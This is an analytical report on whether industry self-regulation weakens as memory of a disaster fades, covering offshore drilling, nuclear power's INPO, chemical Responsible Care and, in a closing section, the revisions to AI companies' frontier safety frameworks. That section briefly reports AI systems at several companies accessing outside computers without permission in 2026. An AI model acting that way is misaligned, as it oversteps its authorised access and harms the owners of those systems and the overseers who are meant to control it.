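HSE (2025) reported at a meeting in May 2025 that leaks had increased in 2024, with a rapid rise to 29 in the last quarter. The increase is less alarming in light of the table, because all of the rise over 2023 came from leaks reportable only under the European rules, and chance could easily explain the six extra significant leaks. But the grades also depend on judgement. HSE told the same meeting that some large gas leaks had received a lower grade because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate.

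Regulators and the industry have both worried about slipping standards. In 2018, thirty years after Piper Alpha, HSE warned offshore companies that safety standards were stagnating, according to HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging "on an unprecedented level," says UK HSE*. The warning led to a set of principles for company leaders on preventing major accidents, and HSE inspected 13 operators between January 2022 and May 2024 to see how they were applying them. HSE (2025) said the inspections had led to major safety improvements, though it was assessing its own programme and it also found remaining risks.

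Two major leaks happened in 2022, while those inspections were under way. OEUK's *HS&E Report 2023* (2023) called the number of leaks "unacceptably high" and warned against complacency. It also called 2022 the safest year to work offshore since records began, because few workers had injuries that kept them off work. The injury rate did not reflect the two major leaks, which could have killed people. The maintenance backlog had also remained "stubbornly flat", and its size varied widely between operators.

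At the May 2025 meeting, the RMT trade union complained that companies were not clearing their maintenance backlogs. It also said that workers were afraid to report concerns and that people were more worried about jobs than safety. This sounds more like the cost pressure Rasmussen described than like forgetting, because workers who expect redundancies have a reason to keep quiet even if they know what happened on Piper Alpha.

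Norway's figures have changed less. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, reports that the number of near misses with the potential for a major accident has been stable since 2013. There were 34 in 2025, not counting helicopter incidents. Five oil or gas leaks occurred that year, and none ignited. Norway's worst offshore accident was in 1980, when the floating platform Alexander Kielland capsized and killed 123 people. A stable count more than thirty years later is evidence against a continuing decline in safety, but it also suggests that Norwegian companies have stopped improving.

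The British figures, like the NRC's, start too late to show whether precautions slipped in the first two decades after Piper Alpha. They do show that safety can improve long after a disaster. The improvement may have come from the safety case, the industry's programmes or renewed concern after Deepwater Horizon.

### How the Center for Offshore Safety differs from the original proposal

The Oil Spill Commission blamed complacency for the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but it also thought the causes were systemic, so another company could have had the same accident. According to the National Academies' summary, the commission also criticised the government's detailed rules and checklist inspections for encouraging companies to believe that compliance was the same as safety.

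The Commission recommended something close to the British safety case. A senior Shell executive and the drilling contractors' trade association also favoured safety cases. Instead, the government required each operator to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a hazard-control programme that outside auditors must check. API had written the underlying standard years earlier, but it was voluntary and many companies had not fully followed it. The National Academies consider the SEMS requirement potentially the most significant reform to follow the disaster.

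The Commission wanted the industry itself to have an independent body similar to INPO. The Center for Offshore Safety differs from that proposal in several ways. It is part of API, though on the technical side, which API organises separately from its lobbying. Companies can drill without joining. The Center develops guidance, accredits SEMS auditors and publishes yearly figures on members' safety, but it does not name the companies responsible for incidents.

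One advantage of placing the Center within API was that the Center avoided the cost of setting up its own administration and could spend more of its money on safety. It later cut its membership fee to a nominal amount, which brought in smaller companies. By the time of the National Academies' 2023 assessment, its members accounted for about 60 per cent of oil and gas production in federal waters.

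Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former federal offshore regulator, gives the Center a mixed review, crediting it with strengthening companies' management systems, influencing the industry's safety culture and spreading good practice. The blog also rejects the common complaint that the industry has neglected process safety in favour of preventing falls and other everyday injuries, citing API standards that companies have long used to analyse hazards on production platforms.

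The blog's main criticism is that the Center's data are incomplete. Members accounted for 78 per cent of the hours worked in 2024, but only two drilling contractors belong, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, is not one of them. No production contractors belong, although they do most of the work on platforms in shallower water. Cox, which had by far the most safety violations in 2024, does not take part.

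The Center's reports for 2020 to 2024 include only 3 of the 12 work-related deaths in federal waters. At least six of the missing deaths involved companies outside the Center, so non-members had at least half the deaths with about 22 per cent of the hours worked. This comparison is rough, since the 22 per cent is for 2024 alone and four of the deaths came from a single crash on a platform's helideck. The Center also left out a death in 2024 during work for one of its own members, so incomplete membership does not explain all the omissions.

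King and Lenox worried that poor performers would join Responsible Care to improve their reputations. Offshore, some poor performers seem not to have joined a voluntary body at all. Such a body can work well for its members and still leave out the company most likely to have the next blowout.

### Assessments six and thirteen years after the accident

In 2016 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that a culture of minimal compliance still existed in the Gulf and warned of a tendency towards drift. It recommended that the SEMS rules require companies to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, as British rules do. The Board's findings came only six years after Deepwater Horizon, so if conduct had been much better in 2011, it must have slipped quickly.

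The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) gives a more favourable assessment and lists many reforms that the government and industry had adopted. The industry had formed two companies able to cap a deepwater well, updated more than 250 standards and improved training in well control. The committee judged that the industry had become better at managing the risk of catastrophe, but relied on expert opinion because the data were too immature to measure that risk. Figures on losses of well control, for example, varied too much from year to year to show a trend.

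Apart from the creation of the Center, the committee saw "little visible evidence" of companies working together on safety culture. Chief executives did not use the Center to put pressure on one another in the way that nuclear industry executives do. The committee identified two obstacles that do not depend on companies forgetting the accident. It thought that fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from sharing information and that the number of competing trade associations made cooperation harder.

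Several other recommendations had also led to little change. Congress had not strengthened protection for whistleblowers. The regulator could require a SEMS only from operators, although contractors do at least 80 per cent of the work. By contrast, North Sea regulators can require contractors to have their own effective management systems. Operators' commitment to SEMS varied widely, but the third round of audits, completed ten years after the disaster, showed progress.

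In some respects API gained influence from the Deepwater Horizon accident. The government made API's safety-management standard compulsory, and the industry's new safety body became part of API. API also writes many of the technical standards that federal rules incorporate. This allows engineers who know the equipment to help write the rules, but companies can also set a low standard for themselves. The Oil Spill Commission criticised API for having done so before the disaster.

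Recent injury and spill figures are encouraging but, like BP's before Macondo, they are little guide to the risk of a blowout. The *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026), from the federal safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, shows that injuries and illnesses serious enough to keep people off work or change their duties fell from 112 in 2024 to 75 in 2025, while hours worked hardly changed. That is a larger fall than chance would usually produce. Spills of less than a barrel fell from 515 in 2021 to 297 in 2025.

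### The well-control rule

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well that should seal it in an emergency. The one at Macondo failed. In April 2016 the government issued a well-control rule that strengthened the requirements for blowout preventers and well design. The rule required drillers to keep a minimum safety margin, have outside experts review equipment and, in some circumstances, have people onshore monitor wells in real time. Some of the requirements, such as paired blades for cutting through the drill pipe, went beyond existing practice at some companies.

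The government began to review the rule in 2017, after President Trump took office. POGO's *Rollback* reports that industry groups asked it to "eliminate any requirements" that went further than API's own standard for blowout preventers, arguing that the extra requirements would increase the risks. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline from Harvard's environmental law programme, cites reports that the regulator had granted 1,700 waivers by the time it published a revised rule in May 2019. If those reports are right, the regulator had relaxed enforcement before it changed the rule.

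The 2019 rule kept most of the 2016 requirements but made exceptions to the safety margin and real-time monitoring easier to get. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) said the changes removed unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. In 2023, under President Biden, the department reversed or revised some of the changes, saying the 2019 rule had weakened certain safety provisions.

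After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration ordered another review. The resulting proposal, published on 23 February (Federal Register, 2026), would change very little. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating the failure of a blowout preventer. They would no longer have to send reports to the government if they had already sent them to its chosen data collector, and they would keep the qualifications of outside reviewers on file instead of submitting them. The government estimated that the changes would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year.

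The timing of these revisions fits changes of president much better than it fits gradual forgetting. The rule became stricter six years after Deepwater Horizon, looser after nine and stricter again after thirteen, with no comparable American accident in between. Fading memory may have made it politically easier to loosen the rule, but it cannot explain why the government tightened it in 2023.

Since 2025, the government has proposed tightening some offshore drilling rules and loosening others. BSEE (2025) planned to update the SEMS rules to a newer API standard with more strategies for managing risk, and to add cybersecurity requirements. In August 2026, the Interior Department proposed loosening its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

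### The merger of the regulators in 2026

Before Deepwater Horizon, one federal agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety. The government then divided the agency so that safety officials would not also be promoting drilling. In April 2026, it announced a plan to reunite the leasing and safety bureaus (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The merger took effect on 10 July, although a separate office still collects the revenue.

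The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that merged the two bureaus, argues that they had duplicated each other's management, computer systems and support staff. It leaves existing safety rules in force and tells the new agency to expand and modernise its inspections. It also says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures rather than the structure of the government's old agency.

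That account is incomplete. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* notes that reviews by the Interior Department and the Oil Spill Commission had called for fundamental reforms, including separate oversight functions. The National Academies give the government some support, since they knew of no compelling evidence that the old agency had overseen the industry improperly. But an agency can have a conflict of interest without anyone acting improperly, for example if its director always has more reason to approve a well than to delay it.

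The merged agency may also have fewer staff. According to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, the administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent, and a House spending bill would cut the safety bureau's budget by 11 per cent. Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration* reports that the acting head of the new agency is also acting director of the leasing bureau, so for now the same person is in charge of leasing and safety.

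The merger is better evidence for fading memory than the changes to the well-control rule, because it reversed a central reform sixteen years after the disaster. But the officials who ordered it discussed Deepwater Horizon in the order and drew a different lesson from it. They also wanted to expand offshore energy and mineral production, which would have been a reason for the merger however well they remembered the accident. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Democrats and environmentalists objected to the reversal of the post-disaster reforms, so the accident still mattered to some people in politics.

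### Erosion or a weak start

The main shortcomings of the Center for Offshore Safety date from its first years, which suggests a weak start more than a later decline. API placed the Center under its own control in 2011, about a year after the accident, while it was still prominent in the news. Membership was voluntary from the beginning. Companies therefore avoided the strongest version of the Commission's proposal before memory of the accident could have faded much.

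The Center has since attracted more members and continued to publish guidance and safety figures. Companies' management systems also seem to have improved, at least until 2020. Together with the Chemical Safety Board's 2016 finding of minimal compliance, these changes suggest slow growth from a low level.

Some parts of the response did fade. The National Academies found that the safety regulator had shown significant leadership on safety culture from 2012 to 2016, when it published a set of principles and encouraged companies to adopt them, but saw little sign that it had focused on the subject since. In this case the government, rather than the industry, seems to have let its efforts weaken. A research institute that the regulator founded after the disaster also ran short of money and lost industry support, but the government later revived it with much better funding.

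Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by giving old and new SEMS audits to the same reviewers, with dates and company names removed. If the reviewers found the early audits more demanding, that would be good evidence of erosion. Researchers could also check whether standards had fallen furthest at companies where most of the managers from 2010 had left. If standards had been weak from the start, there should be little difference between early and late audits, and no particular connection with staff turnover.

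It would also help to know the Center's budget and staff for each year since 2011, and how often chief executives took part in its work. If the Center was once well funded and had senior leaders' attention, then gradually lost both, that would be clear erosion even if its membership had grown. Outsiders would need the companies' cooperation for most of these tests, because the regulator does not release its safety profiles of individual operators and the Center's published figures do not show which companies are getting worse.

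## What can keep self-regulation strong after the memory has faded

Premise 3 is that self-regulation rests only on the memory of its founding disaster. INPO is a good test because American nuclear operators have had more than 45 years to forget Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO's methods in detail. If every American nuclear executive woke up tomorrow with no knowledge of the accident, parts of INPO would carry on much as before, while others would depend on whether the executives could work out why those parts were needed.

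### INPO's reviews and ratings

INPO evaluates each nuclear site about every two years. When the Oil Spill Commission described the process in 2011, a team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the site, and took another week or two to write and discuss their report. They also watched crews handle simulated emergencies. The plant then had to say in writing how it would address each problem the team found.

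INPO's plant review visits would probably continue even if everyone forgot the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO had about 400 employees in 2011 and a budget of about $100 million. Companies also benefit from the visits in a way that doesn't depend on remembering the accident, because reviewers pick up ideas for their own plants. But the reviewers could become less strict even if the visits stayed on schedule.

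INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The plants had improved a great deal by then, which may fully explain this, but reviewers could also have become reluctant to give a 5.

Once a year the chief executives meet privately, and INPO's president shows them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it there. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive who described the meeting to Rees as "management by embarrassment". He said that those with the best plants "kind of puff up and get a big smile", while those at the bottom feel uneasy.

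People who had never heard of Three Mile Island would still dislike coming last in front of their peers. But peer pressure also depends on executives caring how other companies run their plants. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, inspired the title of Rees's book when he told fellow executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee", because an accident at one plant could close them all. In 2010 Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that the industry knew "we sink or swim together". A new executive could learn this from what happened to Japan's reactors after Fukushima, but might not feel it as strongly.

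INPO's reviewers wrote cautiously even when memory of the accident was fresh. At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of them and found them tactful and restrained, because the chief executives were nervous about the risks of frank reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said this led to more candid discussions.

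Peer pressure also had limits when the accident was recent. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. INPO responded with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the company did not fix the problems. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. People in the industry treated the executives' removal as proof of INPO's power, although it had taken more than three years and a government order.

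Ellis told the Oil Spill Commission that INPO had persuaded some companies to close plants or delay start-up until they resolved safety issues. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that these cases came from INPO's first 15 years, which ended in about 1994. Plants may have improved so much that INPO no longer needed to do this, or INPO may have become less willing to.

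### Insurance and shared liability

American nuclear companies insure their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer. NEIL's representatives can see INPO's ratings at least once a year, and NEIL charges less to insure sites with top ratings. It also expects members to belong to INPO. A company that left would have to show how it would get equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had ever done so, according to the Oil Spill Commission. In March 1980, William Lee had told regulators to expect a link of this kind.

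After Three Mile Island, the NRC also began to require insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion, and only NEIL sells this cover, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A company therefore needs NEIL's insurance to run a reactor, and in practice it needs INPO to stay with NEIL. Even executives who had forgotten the accident would learn about INPO from the insurance contract.

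These requirements keep companies in INPO but don't ensure that its reviews stay strict. If reviewers became too generous, NEIL would charge some plants too little and might not notice until the claims arrived. It would probably find out before a meltdown, because it also covers losses from power interruptions, which are much more common. NEIL's members also have money at stake, because after a large loss it can charge each member ten times that member's annual premium. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* notes that it has never done so.

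The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for harm to the public. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must pay a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, these payments could total about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent could raise the maximum to about $166 million per reactor.

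This would apply whether or not anyone remembered Three Mile Island, but it gives companies only a small reason to police one another. At the accident rate assumed earlier, one per 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 95 reactors has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of a severe accident each year. Even if every such accident used up the whole pool, the expected annual cost per reactor would be

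$$0.0095 \times \$158\text{ million} \approx \$1.5\text{ million}$$

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that ran at 90 per cent of capacity and sold its electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour would take in about $394 million a year. The expected cost of the shared liability would be about 0.4 per cent of that.

A repeat of Three Mile Island would probably not trigger the shared payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, far below today's $500 million threshold. Other operators suffered more from the loss of public trust and the stricter regulation that followed.

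Congress added the shared payments in 1975, four years before the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that operators did not create a mutual or an effective self-regulatory body in that time. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that companies pay this liability only after an accident but pay premiums in advance. An annual bill that rises when a plant's rating falls is harder to ignore. The shared liability was evidently too weak to make operators create INPO, though it may help to sustain it.

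### The regulator behind INPO

INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants, and the two meet four times a year. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that INPO had twice chosen to reveal its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. This possibility gives companies a reason to listen to their peers. According to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010), William Reilly, co-chair of the Oil Spill Commission, thought an offshore equivalent would also need to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority".

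The NRC would keep its legal powers even if everyone forgot Three Mile Island, but companies would fear those powers less if they thought politicians would object to their use. The 2026 inspection cuts left the powers in place but made inspectors less likely to find problems. Taylor and Wolak also report a complaint that the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO and often adopts INPO's standards. Both could weaken if the NRC relaxes because it trusts INPO and companies take INPO less seriously as a result.

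### Why INPO is hard to copy

In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) asked why INPO works and why other industries cannot replicate it. The medical, refining and oil industries had all explored the idea. He listed several advantages nuclear power had over them: a single event had transformed the industry, its companies were regional and competed little, they used essentially identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect. He also credited Lee's leadership and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory.

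Only the first of these advantages depends on a disaster. The others would remain if everyone forgot it, and they make it easier for a company to let a rival's engineers inspect its plant. But most of them existed before 1979, and Rees reported that officials still remembered each utility in that period behaving like an "island unto itself". An industry may therefore need a disaster to start cooperating but not to keep doing so.

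Some of INPO's advantages have weakened for reasons unrelated to memory. Taylor and Wolak warned that more nuclear plants were selling electricity in competitive markets, where the price averaged $50 to $60 a megawatt-hour but had reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011. At the higher price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stopped for an hour to check a fault would lose about $3 million in sales, rather than about $50,000 on an ordinary day. An owner who remembered Three Mile Island well could still be tempted to delay the check, though Hausman's study of competitive markets suggests that most owners did not give in to that temptation.

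### Responsible Care, with and without outside checks

The industry behind Responsible Care had a terrible disaster but built few supports of this kind. Until 2002, the American version of the program had no penalties and no outside checks.

King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's association with non-members and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In one analysis, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. Another, designed to account for companies choosing whether to join, found no statistically significant effect of membership.

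Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this second result was hard to interpret because it relied on the few plants whose membership had changed, and because the output figures were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They therefore studied a larger sample of 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. The main difficulty was that companies that join Responsible Care may differ from those that don't, so they used conditions at a company's other plants to address this. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana then belongs to the programme for reasons that have little to do with local conditions.

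On average, members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee more than comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent. That would cancel roughly a year of progress, since the average for all plants was falling by about 6 per cent a year.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for differences between companies. Without any adjustment, this measure of pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and only 2.6 per cent a year elsewhere. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. And pollution is a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal, so the programme could have prevented accidents without reducing pollution.

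Even so, the study is evidence that a recent disaster is not enough to make self-regulation work. The data begin only four years after Bhopal, and the finding held for various parts of the period. If memory of the disaster had driven members to cut pollution, the programme should have worked well at first and then weakened.

The chemical association also relied on peer pressure and thought that shaming was its most effective tool. But its executives had only the grades that companies gave themselves, so a poor performer could avoid embarrassment by submitting a flattering report. At INPO's annual meeting, the grades came from people who had spent two weeks inside the plant. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the programmes, although INPO also had a simpler task because it supervised 26 utilities rather than about 180 chemical companies.

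The American association later replaced its codes with a new management system and added outside certification. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, the association pointed to these changes and to a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). There is little evidence on whether certification worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end just before it began.

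Part of the programme also resembles a legal duty. The Clean Air Act requires companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and carry out a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that these requirements have much in common with Responsible Care. The law applies even if a company's managers have never heard of Bhopal or the company never joined the association.

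### Devices that renew memory

Companies can also try to slow the forgetting itself, which in the earlier model helps mainly in the first two decades.

INPO posts lessons from individual plants on a private website, without naming the plants. This kind of sharing may have helped after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after the accident, most at the plants where it had been highest. But the NRC changed its oversight in the same years, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from shared reports. Staff at Davis-Besse received such warnings but failed to apply them.

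Governments can make companies report precursors whether or not managers remember why reporting matters. But the reports may do little to keep people alert if readers take a near miss as a sign that the system is resilient, as in the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues. The rules could therefore also require companies to include a sentence on how the event might have ended.

The best-known advocate of teaching old accidents was Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who argued that organisations have no memory. He wanted companies to keep describing past accidents in training and safety bulletins, and to write the reason for each instruction beside it. He also advised them never to remove equipment or abandon a procedure until they knew why their predecessors had introduced it. This would help the manager in the earlier example who is about to stop paying two people to check a valve.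 The advice is sensible and costs little, but Kletz argued for it mainly from case histories, and there seems to be no controlled evidence that it prevents accidents.

In Gallagher's flood data, television coverage alone raised insurance sales for a few years, which gives some indirect support for teaching people about accidents they did not experience. If engineers respond similarly, a course on past accidents would have some effect but would need repeating every few years.

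There is even less evidence that anniversaries and memorials help, and remembering a past disaster can also mislead. The Japanese government's report on Fukushima, as summarised by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, found that the plant's designers had relied on folklore and physical traces of earlier tsunamis and had not adequately considered how often very large earthquakes recur. The American oil industry made a related mistake after the Exxon Valdez spill. It improved tanker safety but did little to apply the lessons to offshore drilling.

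### Accidents elsewhere as reminders

Real accidents are probably the strongest reminders. If the effect of memory halved every five years and an accident somewhere in the world fully restored it every ten, it would never fall below 25 per cent of its original strength. If each distant accident instead added only a third as much as the original disaster did, like the televised floods, the effect would eventually vary between about 11 and 44 per cent. With no further accidents, it would be below half of 1 per cent after forty years.

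People can also find reasons to ignore an accident in another country. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists three common responses: we don't build reactors that way, we don't operate them that way, and we understand the physics. The first was somewhat plausible after Chernobyl but much harder to claim after Fukushima, because reactors of Fukushima's design were operating around the world.

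An industry that prevents accidents loses the reminders that might have kept it careful. An industry with no accidents to remember, at home or abroad, has to rely on near misses, disasters in other industries, and rules that work without any reminder. The lack of accidents makes such rules more important.

### Whether the supports only delay erosion

All these supports may themselves depend on people who remember the disaster. Chief executives sit on INPO's board and could soften its standards. NEIL could drop its membership condition, and Congress could repeal the Price-Anderson Act. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, recalls that some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and that senior executives then reviewed it and gave it more authority. Executives who had forgotten Three Mile Island might have sided with the challengers.

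How far this objection holds depends on what each support rests on.

| Support | What it rests on | If everyone forgot Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Act of Congress, in force until the end of 2065 | Would continue, but is a weak incentive |
| On-site insurance | NRC regulation | Would continue |
| INPO membership | NEIL's conditions | Would continue unless NEIL changed them |
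| Regular reviews | INPO's board and budget | Would probably continue, perhaps less strictly |
| Pressure from other executives | Goodwill, pride and belief in a shared risk | Could weaken without outsiders noticing |
| Threat of a shutdown | Law and political support | Powers would remain, but officials might use them less |

Unlike goodwill, which lapses unless people keep it up, laws and contracts stay in force until somebody changes them. The law requires an inflation adjustment to the shared liability every five years, so it has kept pace with prices without anyone having to think about Three Mile Island. It was $95.8 million per reactor in the mid-2000s, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, and rose from about $121 million to $131 million in November 2018, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Updates Price-Anderson Secondary Layer Protection* (2018). By 2025 it had reached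 about $158 million.

The sceptic is right that no law is permanent. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that Congress would repeal a law, the law would have about an even chance of lasting 34 years. That only delays repeal, but in that time another accident or a serious near miss might renew support for the law. Repeal also happens in public. Opponents of the 2026 merger of the offshore regulators could read the order and object to it, whereas nobody outside the industry would know if INPO began giving a 2 to plants that would once have received a 3.

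The objection therefore applies most strongly to the honesty of the reviews, which no contract can guarantee. NEIL is well placed to check that honesty because it sees the ratings and pays the claims. Every few years, it could test whether highly rated plants still cost it less in claims than low-rated ones. If the difference shrank, reviewers might have become too generous, although the low-rated plants might also have improved. NEIL could tell which by checking whether claims from the highly rated plants had risen.

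## How AI companies' safety frameworks have changed since 2023

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, put nine versions of its safety framework into effect between September 2023 and July 2026. By comparison, the American well-control rule for offshore drilling has had three versions since 2016. Some of Anthropic's revisions added checks on the company, but the best-known one removed the company's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Other developers have also loosened their frameworks, usually with less explanation. In 2026, after AI systems at several companies got into outside computers without permission, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work for weeks at a time.

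### The first frameworks and the Seoul pledge

The idea of a frontier safety framework came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. The first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up.

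OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. In it, OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a programme to look for new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no commitment to look for new risks in the version OpenAI was using two years later.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 only twelve of the twenty had done so. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. These companies broke their promise, but they had no framework to weaken. AI companies also have no common body that could close or lose members, so the first sense of erosion hardly applies to them.

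### How the frameworks scored in 2025

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion was whether a company had stated the most harm it was willing to risk, for example as a number of deaths. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it left the subject out, 25 per cent if it covered the subject partially and 100 per cent if it covered the subject in an exemplary way. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

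Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best clause any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of them could have promised far more by copying existing clauses.

Most companies did fairly well at explaining how they would decide whether to release a model, but much worse on independent checks. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

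These scores suggest a weak start but are not evidence of erosion, because the researchers scored most of the frameworks only once. SaferAI also rated companies in 2024, but it counted research papers and other documents then, so the two sets of ratings do not show a trend.

The scores also measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' other safety work, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, since it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

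### Looser clauses at Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, so the researchers scored both versions of each against the same criteria. Several scores fell between versions, which is better evidence of erosion than the overall scores. The table gives the main changes.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | What weakened |
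|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety arguments after new tests | It may update them if it thinks this necessary | Rules |
| Google DeepMind | Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gives an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is a substantial increase on "historical rates" | Rules |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" oversees them | Enforcement |
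| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | It may show outside teams unredacted documents | Enforcement |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | It may notify them | Rules |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledged that a company might simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

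xAI also removed specific danger thresholds that had appeared in its draft. It did this in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The timing is suspicious, though xAI did not give up numbers altogether. In December METR still described its framework as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

Google DeepMind's revision added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. But it also let the company justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models.

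OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. For the most dangerous models, which it rates Critical, OpenAI still requires safeguards even during development, according to METR.

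Clauses that refer to rivals can lead a whole industry to accept more risk over time. If two companies took turns revising their frameworks, and each allowed 5 per cent more risk than the other, the risk allowed would be 63 per cent higher after ten revisions. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would prevent this if OpenAI kept it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out the opposite danger, that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage when others ignore the thresholds.

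### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of changes, which makes them much easier to follow than changes to Google DeepMind's or xAI's frameworks. The table lists the most important ones.

| Version | Change | Affects | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three | Rules | Looser |
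| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Rules | Stricter |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Rules | Looser |
| 2.1 | New threshold for AI that could help state weapons programmes | Rules | Stricter |
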